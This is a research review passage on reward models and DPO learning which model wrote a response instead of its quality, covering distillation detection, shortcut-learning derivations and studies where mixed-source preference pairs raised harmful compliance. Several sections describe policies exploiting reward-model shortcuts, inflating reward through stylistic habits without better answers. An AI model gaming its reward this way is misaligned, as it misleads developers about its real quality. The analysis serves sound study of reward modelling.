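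$$z_k = \frac{(s_k - s_0) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

To find $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, Ko and colleagues calculated $s_k - s_0$ for texts by Mistral and Llama, then took the average and the standard deviation. A high score means that the add-on helps to predict this text more than it helps with texts from unrelated models. ATLAS assigned each text to the family with the highest score. Ko and colleagues also reported a *rejection rate*, the share of texts that none of the add-ons predicted better than the unmodified model did. All figures are in percent:

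| Student's base model | Stated teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.2 | **93.6** | 5.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | **87.3** | 11.9 | 0.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | **92.9** | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude Opus | 23.0 | **76.4** | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4 | 10.6 | **76.0** | 0.6 |
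| Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 6.1 | **63.3** | 1.5 |

ATLAS assigned the largest share of each of the six students' texts to the stated teacher's family. The two students built on Qwen3 8B are the most useful comparison, because ATLAS assigned them to different teachers despite their shared base model. The base model may explain some of the errors, such as the 30.6% of the Gemini student's texts that ATLAS assigned to GPT. Ko and colleagues don't report a result for Qwen3 8B before distillation, which would have helped to settle this.

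Falcon3 7B and Granite 3.0 8B, which have no reported distillation from the three candidate families, had rejection rates of 68.2% and 74.6%. Their texts were spread over all three families. A high rejection rate is therefore a sign that no candidate fits well.

### When resemblance is evidence of distillation

Ko and colleagues then applied ATLAS to commercial and open models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. ATLAS assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and 92.2% of Grok 4.7's to GPT. These shares are as high as those for the known students. When Desai and colleagues asked current models to name the writer of a text, the models usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude. They suggested distillation as a possible cause.

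The results for MiniMax and for Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, fit Anthropic's reports of distillation attacks. The results for DeepSeek, which Anthropic also named, fit less well because its model resembles GPT. The closest family can change between releases. For example, GPT was the closest family for 56.4% of MiniMax-M3's texts.

Such a result is strong evidence of distillation only if undistilled models rarely produce it. All six known students resembled their teachers, but the evidence on undistilled models is thin because the comparison group has only two models, both from late 2024. Rejection rates for the commercial models were at most 0.4%, lower than for any of the known students. Recent chat models may have so much in common that one of the three add-ons nearly always helps.

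A classifier can also find a strong resemblance between two models when the true author is not among its options. Sun and colleagues used their five chat systems and Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. They left each model out of the training data in turn and recorded which of the other five the classifier named as the author of the missing model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It had to choose one of the five, so the figure shows only that ChatGPT was the closest of them. Grok could have learned from ChatGPT's answers, from web pages that contain them, or from human writers who were given similar instructions.

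The same test shows that resemblance between two models doesn't reveal which one was trained on the other's output. With ChatGPT left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. Phi-4 came out about four months after that version of GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been trained on Phi-4's output. The classifier also attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4, but a common source such as ChatGPT would explain that as well as training on Phi-4's output would.

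A model's statements about itself are open to the same doubt. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) includes an answer in which DeepSeek-V3 calls itself ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's outputs could cause this, but so could training on web pages where chatbots call themselves ChatGPT.

An earlier version of the suspected student makes the evidence much stronger. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much the probability of each candidate teacher's answers rose from the earlier version to the later one. This comparison removes any resemblance to a teacher that the earlier version already had. The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students they had distilled themselves. Without the earlier version, the same probabilities never identified two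 of the three teachers.

The method can still name the wrong teacher when the true one isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues tested the method by removing the true teacher. It then named a wrong model for none of the 19 students when the data used to set the threshold included other students of the same teacher, but for five when it didn't. The method also needs the student's probabilities and, for reasoning models, the teacher's full reasoning. It identified the teacher of all seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 when it had the reasoning, but of none when it had only the final answers. Many commercial models show only a final answer or a summary of their reasoning, so an investigator often can't use this method on them.

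## Why a reward model can learn the generator instead of the quality

A reward model is trained to predict which responses are labelled "chosen". When one generator's responses get that label more often than another's, recognizing the generator improves the prediction, so the model can learn to do this without being explicitly trained to identify generators. How much recognizing the generator helps depends on how the dataset's creators paired and labelled the responses.

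### How mixed-source pairs arise

The easiest way to make preference pairs is to label a strong model's answer as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected, without comparing the two. Intel's dataset orca_dpo_pairs is an example. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its chosen answers come from GPT-4 and its rejected ones from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. According to a tutorial by Argilla, a maker of data-preparation tools, the dataset has 12,859 pairs and four columns: the system prompt, the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. No column names the generator, but the chosen answer is always GPT-4's, so a reward model that recognizes GPT-4's writing can predict every label.

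In other recipes, the generator also determines the label. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) pairs answers from two models in the same family and always labels the larger model's answer as chosen, for example Qwen2.5 3B over Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some developers take the rejected answers from the model they are about to train and the chosen ones from people or a stronger model.

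The main alternative is to have a judge rank answers from a pool of models. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), four of the 17 models in the pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4 rates the answers. For the detailed ratings, GPT-4 was given all four answers at once so that it could compare them. A developer can then turn the ratings into pairs, for example by taking the highest-rated answer as chosen and a lower-rated one as rejected. A weak model's answer can win if it is good, so the generator only partly determines the label.

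Drawing answers from a pool of models doesn't hide which model wrote each one, however. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists 63,932 prompts, which comes to about 15,000 answers per model if the sampling was even. That is several times as many as Ko and colleagues' classifier needed for high accuracy, though their classifier only had to choose among five models.

The more unequal the models in a judged pool are, the more closely the labels follow the generator. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI-generated video, measured this in existing collections of human preferences. In one collection, the weakest generator won 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest won 80.9%. The identities of the two generators alone were enough to predict 74.1% to 78.2% of the labels, depending on the collection. The same calculation applies to text models, though they may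 be closer in quality than these video models.

In a same-source pair, the generator can't predict the label at all, because both responses have the same one.

### When one generator always wins

To see what training does with such data, write the reward model's score as a content term plus a bonus for one generator, A:

$$r(x, y) = c(x, y) + g \cdot a(y)$$

Here $a(y)$ is 1 if A wrote the response and 0 otherwise. The bonus $g$ stands for everything that A's habits, such as a stock opening or bold list titles, add to the score, because a real reward model has no separate variable for the generator.

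Suppose that A's response is the chosen one in every pair, as GPT-4's is in orca_dpo_pairs. The margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is then $m = \Delta c + g$, where $\Delta c$ is the difference in the content term. The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\ln \sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to the bonus is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -\sigma(-m)$$

Since $\sigma(-m)$ is always positive, raising $g$ lowers the loss whatever the two responses contain, so no finite bonus minimizes it. In practice, $g$ stops growing because training ends or some other part of the procedure limits it.

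The slope with respect to $\Delta c$ is also $-\sigma(-m)$, so this one factor sets how strongly a pair trains the content term too. It shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin | Loss | Training signal $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Once the bonus reaches 4, a pair of equally good answers has a margin of 4 even if the content term has learned nothing. Because the reward model already predicts the label, the signal left for content drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.018, and the model almost stops learning from the pair.

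The bonus tends to grow first because every pair pushes it in the same direction. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, for example, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on new facts, then paired reference answers, labelled as chosen, with the model's own answers, labelled as rejected. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model already had the facts right, so the answers differed only in style. They treat the margin as the sum of a factual part, which varies from pair to pair, and a style part, which all pairs share because all the rejected answers come from one model. In their illustration, five pairs differ in style and two of them also differ in their facts, so ordinary DPO takes five steps toward the style and two toward the facts.

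*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for a simplified form of DPO. Any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones gains weight from the first update. At that update, the training signal is 0.5 for every pair, and the gain is proportional to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

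### When one generator usually wins

If A wins only a share $p$ of its mixed-source pairs, a larger bonus lowers the loss on those pairs and raises it on the rest. For a score that depends on nothing but the generator, the average loss is

$$L(g) = -p \ln \sigma(g) - (1 - p) \ln \sigma(-g)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(g) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(g) = p$. The best bonus is therefore the log-odds of $p$:

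$$g^* = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

| Share of pairs that A wins | Best bonus | Average loss | Average training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.02 |

When A wins 80% of the pairs, the signal is 0.2 on each pair it wins and 0.8 on each pair it loses. Each pair A loses therefore counts four times as much, and these are the pairs where judging by the generator picks the wrong response. The average signal is 0.32, so the content term still has a good deal to learn from. When A wins 99% of the pairs, the average falls to about 0.02, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

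The same responses can fall in different rows of this table depending on how they are labeled. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it agreed with the rule "the larger model wins" in 80.5% of cases. The best bonus is unlimited under the rule, because the larger model wins every pair, but only about 1.42 under GPT-4o's labels.

With many generators, the reward model can give each one its own bonus. Finding the best bonuses then means ranking the generators by their wins and losses, the task the Bradley-Terry model was designed for.

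#### Pooling and single habits

A reward model can also pick up individual habits without separating all the generators. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one habit predicts the label when the same two models supply every pair. Suppose that the habit appears in a share $q_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $q_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who always picks the response with the habit, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it, is right with probability

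$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|q_c - q_r|$$

If the chosen model uses bold type in 90% of its answers and the rejected one in 30%, bold type alone predicts 80% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

With a pool of models, the differences in a habit are averaged over all pairs before the formula is applied. These differences cancel if models that use more bold type lose as often as they win, but not if the stronger models share a habit, such as writing longer answers. A larger pool doesn't help in that case, because the problem comes from the models themselves rather than the choice of a particular pair.

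An average over the whole dataset can also hide a pattern that matters within one subject. Suppose the chosen model uses more headings than the rejected one in maths answers and fewer in programming answers. Headings then predict nothing overall, but a reward model can easily tell maths from programming and learn a separate preference for each.

### When the shortcut does harm

A reward model that learns the generator instead of the quality is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is supposed to measure. A cue to which model wrote a response becomes a harmful shortcut when the reward model can detect it in the text, it correlates with the label, it is easier to learn than quality, and the correlation doesn't hold where the reward model is used.

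A reward model scores each response separately, so it has to identify the generator from a single text. With enough training data, it is easy to tell apart models from different developers, but often harder to tell apart models from one family. Pairing models from one family weakens the cue but doesn't reliably remove it. Curci and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems using only formatting features, excluding length. Its AUROC was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another (0.5 is chance).

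Length is also a much stronger cue for some pairs of related models than for others. In the same study, Gemma 2 27B gave a longer answer than Gemma 2 9B 87% of the time, but OLMo 2 7B gave a longer answer than OLMo 2 1B only 48% of the time.

Generator cues are often much simpler to detect than quality. Judging a proof requires following its argument, and what makes a proof good has little in common with what makes a recipe good. An opening word like "Certainly" is a single token that looks the same in both. Quality may be easier to detect for a reward model that starts from a capable language model than for one that starts from a small model, so how much simpler the generator cues are depends on the reward model as well as the data.

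The last condition determines whether the shortcut causes harm. Moya and colleagues show that relying on such a feature is harmless as long as the feature keeps the same relation to the label. If that relation changes, adding more pairs of the original kind does not remove the resulting error. In their test with invented hotel descriptions, accuracy fell from 92% to 64% when they reversed the relation.

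If the relation breaks, a change of generator is a likely cause. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the link between an answer's real merits and its correct score would stay the same if someone collected the data again with a different answer generator, but that correlations with length or formatting might not. Developers routinely change the generator, because they train the reward model on answers from one set of models and then use it to score a new model's answers.

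The new model's answers to a prompt also all come from one source. Suppose a reward model has learned only the generator, and A wins 80% of the mixed-source pairs. The reward model then gets 80% of held-out pairs right if they have the same two sources, but only 50% of same-source pairs, a drop that ordinary held-out accuracy can't reveal. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines shortcut behaviour by this kind of drop, in which accuracy is much lower on data where quality varies as before but the cue no longer correlates with the chosen response.

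### What happens when a policy can imitate the style

The language model that a developer trains against a reward model is called the *policy*. Its training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with $\beta$ as the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on its reward:

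$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally good but only one has the favoured style, the odds of that one over the other rise by a factor of $e^{g/\beta}$. With the bonus of 1.39 from above, this factor is 16 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about a million when $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy that used the style in 1% of its answers before training would then use it in about 14% of them when $\beta$ is 0.5, and in nearly all of them when $\beta$ is 0.1. Actual training usually stops well short of this ideal solution, and differences in content are amplified in the same way. But the policy can adopt a stock opening or bold titles much more easily than it can become more accurate, so the style is likely to change first.

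Once nearly all of the policy's answers have the style, they all get the bonus, so it no longer affects which answer scores highest. The average reward has gone up, although the answers may be no better. Any further improvement depends on the content term, which learned less than it could have because the bonus already accounted for most of the labels. *DynaCF* (2026) points out that policy training can amplify a reward model's shortcuts in this way.

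A policy can also overshoot the style it learned from. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer, already more than either kind of example. Afterwards it wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. When they instead fine-tuned the model on the three-heading responses, the average fell from 5.9 to 4.4. Fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, whereas a preference pair only shows which direction is better, not how far to go. A policy trained to prefer GPT-4's answers to a weaker model's might therefore show GPT-4's habits more often than GPT-4 does.

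### When the favoured generator really is better

GPT-4's answers were surely better than a 13B Llama model's most of the time. If model A gives a better answer than model B in 80% of pairs, then knowing that A wrote an answer is evidence that it's the better one, and a judge who can't tell which is better should guess A's. Adding a bonus to A's answers can therefore make a reward model more accurate on these pairs.

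With a judge's labels, this bonus partly makes up for what the content term misses. If the labels depended only on quality, and the content term measured quality exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula requires, the best bonus would be zero, however often A won. The bonus is useful only because real reward models measure quality imperfectly. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) calls this route leakage: style differences that correlate with quality differences take over some of the predictive value of quality. Better measurement of quality should therefore make the bonus smaller. But labels assigned by a rule such as "GPT-4 wins" follow the generator even when the weaker model gave the better answer, so the bonus lowers the loss however well the reward model measures quality.

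Preference labels can be useful for training even when they depend only on which model wrote each response. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model with DPO on their pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The developers' own preference data, which used a pool of stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Geng and colleagues argue that training helps as long as the average difference in quality gives a stronger signal than the irrelevant differences do. The recipe evidently doesn't always work, since Curci and colleagues got much worse results when they tested it on other models.

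The training pairs alone may not show whether a reward model has learned quality or the generator. In orca_dpo_pairs, a score for accurate and complete answers would agree with a score for GPT-4's style on most pairs. Where the Llama answer was better, the label still marks GPT-4's answer as preferred. A reward model could therefore reach high accuracy on these pairs by learning either one. Judged pools are more informative because they include pairs that the stronger model loses, which a generator score would get wrong, and pairs from the same source, which it has no basis for ranking.

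Where such pairs are missing or rare, developers have to create them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends targeted interventions in data collection because passively collected preferences have inherent limits. For example, a developer could insert a factual error into a GPT-4 answer without changing its style, or rewrite a Llama answer in GPT-4's style without changing what it says. If the reward model has learned quality, its score should fall for the answer with the error and stay about the same for the restyled one.

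### Recoverable does not mean used

High attribution accuracy on a preference dataset shows that a reward model could learn to score responses by their generator instead of their quality, but not that it will. An attribution classifier learns whatever separates the generators, while a reward model's training favours a generator cue only if the cue helps to predict preferences. Suppose that a classifier identifies every generator in a pool with 97% accuracy, but that each generator wins half of its pairs against every other, on every subject. The reward model then can't predict preferences better by adding a bonus to the scores of any generator, so the best bonus for each is zero.

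Low attribution accuracy is only weak evidence that a dataset is safe, because it may reflect a weak classifier. A reward model built on a large language model can use patterns that a TF-IDF classifier misses.

To find out whether a reward model uses a cue, one has to change the cue, leave the content alone, and see whether the scores change. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, ran a test of this kind by comparing reward models' accuracy on the original responses and on paraphrases. The models' preferences survived the paraphrasing, from which it concluded that they don't rely on superficial cues.

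That is better evidence than attribution accuracy would be, but much of a model's signature survives paraphrasing. The benchmark paper also cites a word overlap of about 0.4, measured by ROUGE-1, as evidence that its chosen and rejected responses are close in style. Sun and colleagues found a higher average overlap between responses from models that their classifier could easily tell apart. Overlap depends on the length and subject of the texts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a value of 0.4 doesn't rule out a recognizable style.

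## Evidence that preference training picks up the generator

If a reward model has learned to score the generator, that generator's answers should get higher scores than their quality warrants. Detecting this requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from a reward model, usually human votes.

### Answers that reward models overvalue

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model with rating $E_O$ should beat one with rating $E_R$ in this share of comparisons, where a tie counts as half a win:

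$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_O)/400}}$$

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, checked whether reward models agree with these ratings. A reward model scores both models' answers to the same prompts, and the average of $\sigma(s_O - s_R)$ over all prompts is the share of wins it predicts, $\hat P$. Their measure of disagreement, the *Mismatch Degree*, is

$$\frac{|\hat P - P|}{\max(P,\, 1 - P)}$$

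They used answers by 24 models to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose rankings closely follow the Arena's. All five reward models they tested broadly agreed with the ratings, but some models got far more than their due. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model with further training by SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its rating was 1216 and GPT-4o mini's was 1272, so it should win 42% of comparisons between the two. The last column below works back from the Mismatch Degree to the share of wins that each reward model predicted, assuming that all five erred upward:

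| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Predicted share of wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 79 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 0.554 | 74 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 0.508 | 71 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b | 0.162 | 51 |

The SimPO training seems to matter more than the underlying Gemma model. The Skywork reward model's Mismatch Degree was only 0.155 for the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it against GPT-4o mini. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models on AlpacaEval, many small models with preference training ranked near the top.

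This leaves two explanations. The reward models may have learned the style of these models from their training pairs, or preference training may have taught these models to write what reward models already score highly. Either would produce the same mismatch. Arena votes also aren't a pure measure of quality, since voters react to formatting too.

#### Correcting the scores

Zhu and colleagues treat the problem as a bonus for one generator, like the one in the derivation of the shortcut. To correct it, they look for a single number to add to all of the overvalued model's scores so that $\hat P$ matches $P$. If every pair had the same margin, lowering $\hat P$ from 79% to 42% would take a shift of about −1.65 points. They then relabel 20,000 pairs using the shifted scores and train the reward model on those pairs.

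For comparison, they trained another copy on the same responses with labels from the unshifted scores. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, includes correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The Skywork model's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions was 68.7% at first, 68.9% after training on the unshifted labels and 73.9% after training on the shifted ones. Its Mismatch Degree for the two generators fell from 0.639 to 0.03. The other reward models gained less, and the one with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse overall. Training the Skywork model on 55,000 real Arena comparisons left the mismatch at 0.459 and lowered its overall RM-Bench accuracy from 69.9% to 60.4%.

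The training sets with shifted and unshifted labels contain the same responses and differ only in a shift of the labels against one generator, Gemma. That shift was evidently enough to change how the reward model ranks generators. The reward model could have learned this from features such as emoji use, without recognizing Gemma itself. Chosen responses contained 2.38 times as many emojis as rejected ones under the unshifted labels, but 0.61 times as many under the shifted ones.

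Language models used as judges can have the same bias. Zhu and colleagues had several of them compare responses from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and DeepSeek-V3 to 1,000 prompts. Arena ratings imply that DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of these comparisons. It won 34% with Skywork-Critic, a judge fine-tuned on preference data, but 78% with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 76% with Qwen3-8B. This fits the argument that the bonus shrinks as the measure of quality improves, though the evidence comes from only one pair of generators.

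### Rewards for a familiar style

A reward model could also favour a way of writing, whichever model produced the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To score each response, they took its log-probability per byte under one of the ten and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high score means that the text is especially typical of that model. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the reward for 4,800 responses from 24 generators to 2,400 prompts.

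The table shows half of the ten language models for each of the five reward models:

| Style of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
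| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| *Average size, all ten* | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variance in the reward ranks that is associated with style. An average correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1%. For individual language models, Fein and colleagues give a range of 4% to 16%, and the largest correlation in their results, 0.37, corresponds to 14%.

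All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B. They may be rewarding its style, or the text to which Qwen, a fairly strong model, assigns high probability may be better than the text Llama 2 favors. The analysis has no separate measure of quality, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. It also pools responses to different prompts, so subject matter may contribute. For example, if a language model predicts code unusually well and answers with code get high rewards, its probabilities will correlate with the rewards whatever the style.

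Training data may explain one pattern. The three Skywork reward models, which share a training procedure but not a base model, all gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, while the older DeBERTa model gave it higher scores.

### A lean toward the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, its *base model*. In an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes reward models prefer the base model's own answers. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight generators and had many reward models score them. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. They then compared how reward models with different base models ranked the same generator, so the generators didn't have to be equally good.

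Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, and from a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant.

This lean could come from the base model alone, before any training on preference pairs. Malik and colleagues therefore also split the reward models by training data. Some were trained on Skywork's preference data and others on the preference data made for Tulu, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Tulu data includes answers by a Tulu model. Reward models trained on it ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's data did, and the lean toward the base model remained within each group. So both the base model and the data seem to matter. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the source of the answers caused the higher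 ranking.

The match between reward model and policy matters in later training too. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy, reward models built on Tulu and trained on Tulu preference data led to average scores of 59.5 to 60.7, excluding some deliberately poor reward models. Reward models built on Llama led to only 54.5 to 56.4, although they had done better on the benchmark itself. Fein and colleagues suggest that a preference for a familiar style could partly explain this.

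### From an imbalance in the data to a preference

None of these studies varied only the generators in the training pairs. The measurements of overvaluation and style describe reward models that were already trained. Zhu and colleagues' correction changes the labels but keeps the responses, and Malik and colleagues' comparison changes the whole dataset.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead traced individual writing habits from the training data to the reward model. They had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it to exaggerate one feature, such as list formatting or technical jargon. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so any difference in their scores can't be due to which model wrote them. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork's data and examined 2,500 pairs from that data.

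When only one response in a training pair had a list-like structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of the test pairs. A mild imbalance in the data can turn into a nearly uniform preference because, when two responses have the same content, even a tiny bonus for structure decides which one scores higher. If a score depended on structure alone, the bonus that best fits the 65.5% rate would be only 0.64 points.

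People liked the structured versions too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. This is good evidence that reward models rely on surface habits more than people do. Many such habits differ between generators, so the generator could plausibly affect the score through them.

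### DPO on pairs from different sources

The largest effects come from DPO. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues built preference pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained six models of 7 to 8 billion weights on each version. All six had already received ordinary fine-tuning on general and safety data. Each trained model then answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the *harmful-compliance rate*, the percentage of answers rated 5. "Own" means that the model being trained wrote the response.

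| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred, from the original data | Own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's | Own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model's | Own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
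| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Original pair, human label | Original pair, human label | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best of several own | Worst of several own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

A reward model picked the responses described as "best" and "worst" in the table. In the first three rows, each response's label depended only on its source, not on a comparison of the two responses.

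Pairs made entirely from a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. When GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen ones, the rate rose from 16% to 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29% to 66% for Qwen2.5 7B. It is surprising that GPT-4o's answers made such poor examples, since it was much more capable than any of the six models.

Wang and colleagues point to the training loss as a sign of what went wrong. When each pair had one answer from GPT-4o and one from the model being trained, the loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, leaving almost no training signal. The loss stayed fairly high and fell slowly when both answers came from the model itself.

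They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. For the GPT-4o pairs, its scores were close to 1 for chosen responses and close to 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. For the model's own pairs, the scores overlapped much more. Across all the models and datasets, compliance was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very easy to separate let the model rely on style, while very hard ones may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels. But the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and how the labels were assigned, so the pattern can't establish which level of separability is best.

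General ability hardly changed. Each model's average score on five standard benchmarks stayed within two points across all the ways of building pairs. These results come from separate training runs on general prompts, and some individual scores changed more than the averages. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 47% with the original pairs, but 50% compared with 39% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

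#### Attempts to remove the cue

Wang and colleagues tried to find the feature responsible. They used the pairs whose chosen responses were human-preferred answers, which had led to a compliance rate of 51% for Llama 2 7B. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed list symbols and leftover dialogue markers, and 53% when they kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, any of these changes could be due to chance.

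A generator cue is still possible, because each control removed only one clue and the others may have been enough to identify the generator. But the failed controls aren't evidence for such a cue, because they would also have failed if the effect had a different cause.

### How far the safety result goes

A test of 100 requests is small but large enough to show the main effect. A rate of 56% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and a rate of 16% about seven. The 40-point gap between them is far larger than that, and all six models show a big gap in the same direction. A second set of 10,000 training prompts gave similar results. Small differences, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2 7B, are within the margin of error.

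Relying on one AI judge is a more serious problem, especially because the judge, GPT-4o, also wrote some of the training answers. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which looks for certain keywords. By that measure, the average rate over the six models was 77% with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen answers and 54% with the model's own pairs. Under GPT-4o's judging, the averages were 54% and 14%. The keyword measure therefore shows a gap in the same direction, but of 23 points instead of 40, and it shows no gap for Llama 2 7B.

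The labels are another difficulty, because the source determines them in the three worst designs, while a reward model or a person does in the other four. A model that has had safety fine-tuning will sometimes refuse a harmful request. If its own answer is always the rejected one, DPO makes those refusals less likely, even where the chosen answer is less safe. This would raise harmful compliance even if the model learned no preference for GPT-4o's style. The size of the effect depends on how often the rejected answers were refusals.

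Wang and colleagues describe a variant that could have helped here, in which a reward model picks the winner from GPT-4o's answers and the model's own. The sources stay the same, but the labels depend on judged quality. Their full table of safety results omits this variant.

Mixing responses from several models isn't always harmful. Expanding the pool from six models to 11, including GPT-4o and four larger models, lowered the average compliance rate from 28% to 22%. If having more generators caused the harm, the rate should have risen.

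Finally, the generator's identity is confounded with distance from the trained model's own writing. The three worst designs always pair a rejected response from the model itself with a chosen response from another source, so DPO pushes the model away from its usual way of answering, whoever wrote the chosen response. The safest design uses only the model's own text.

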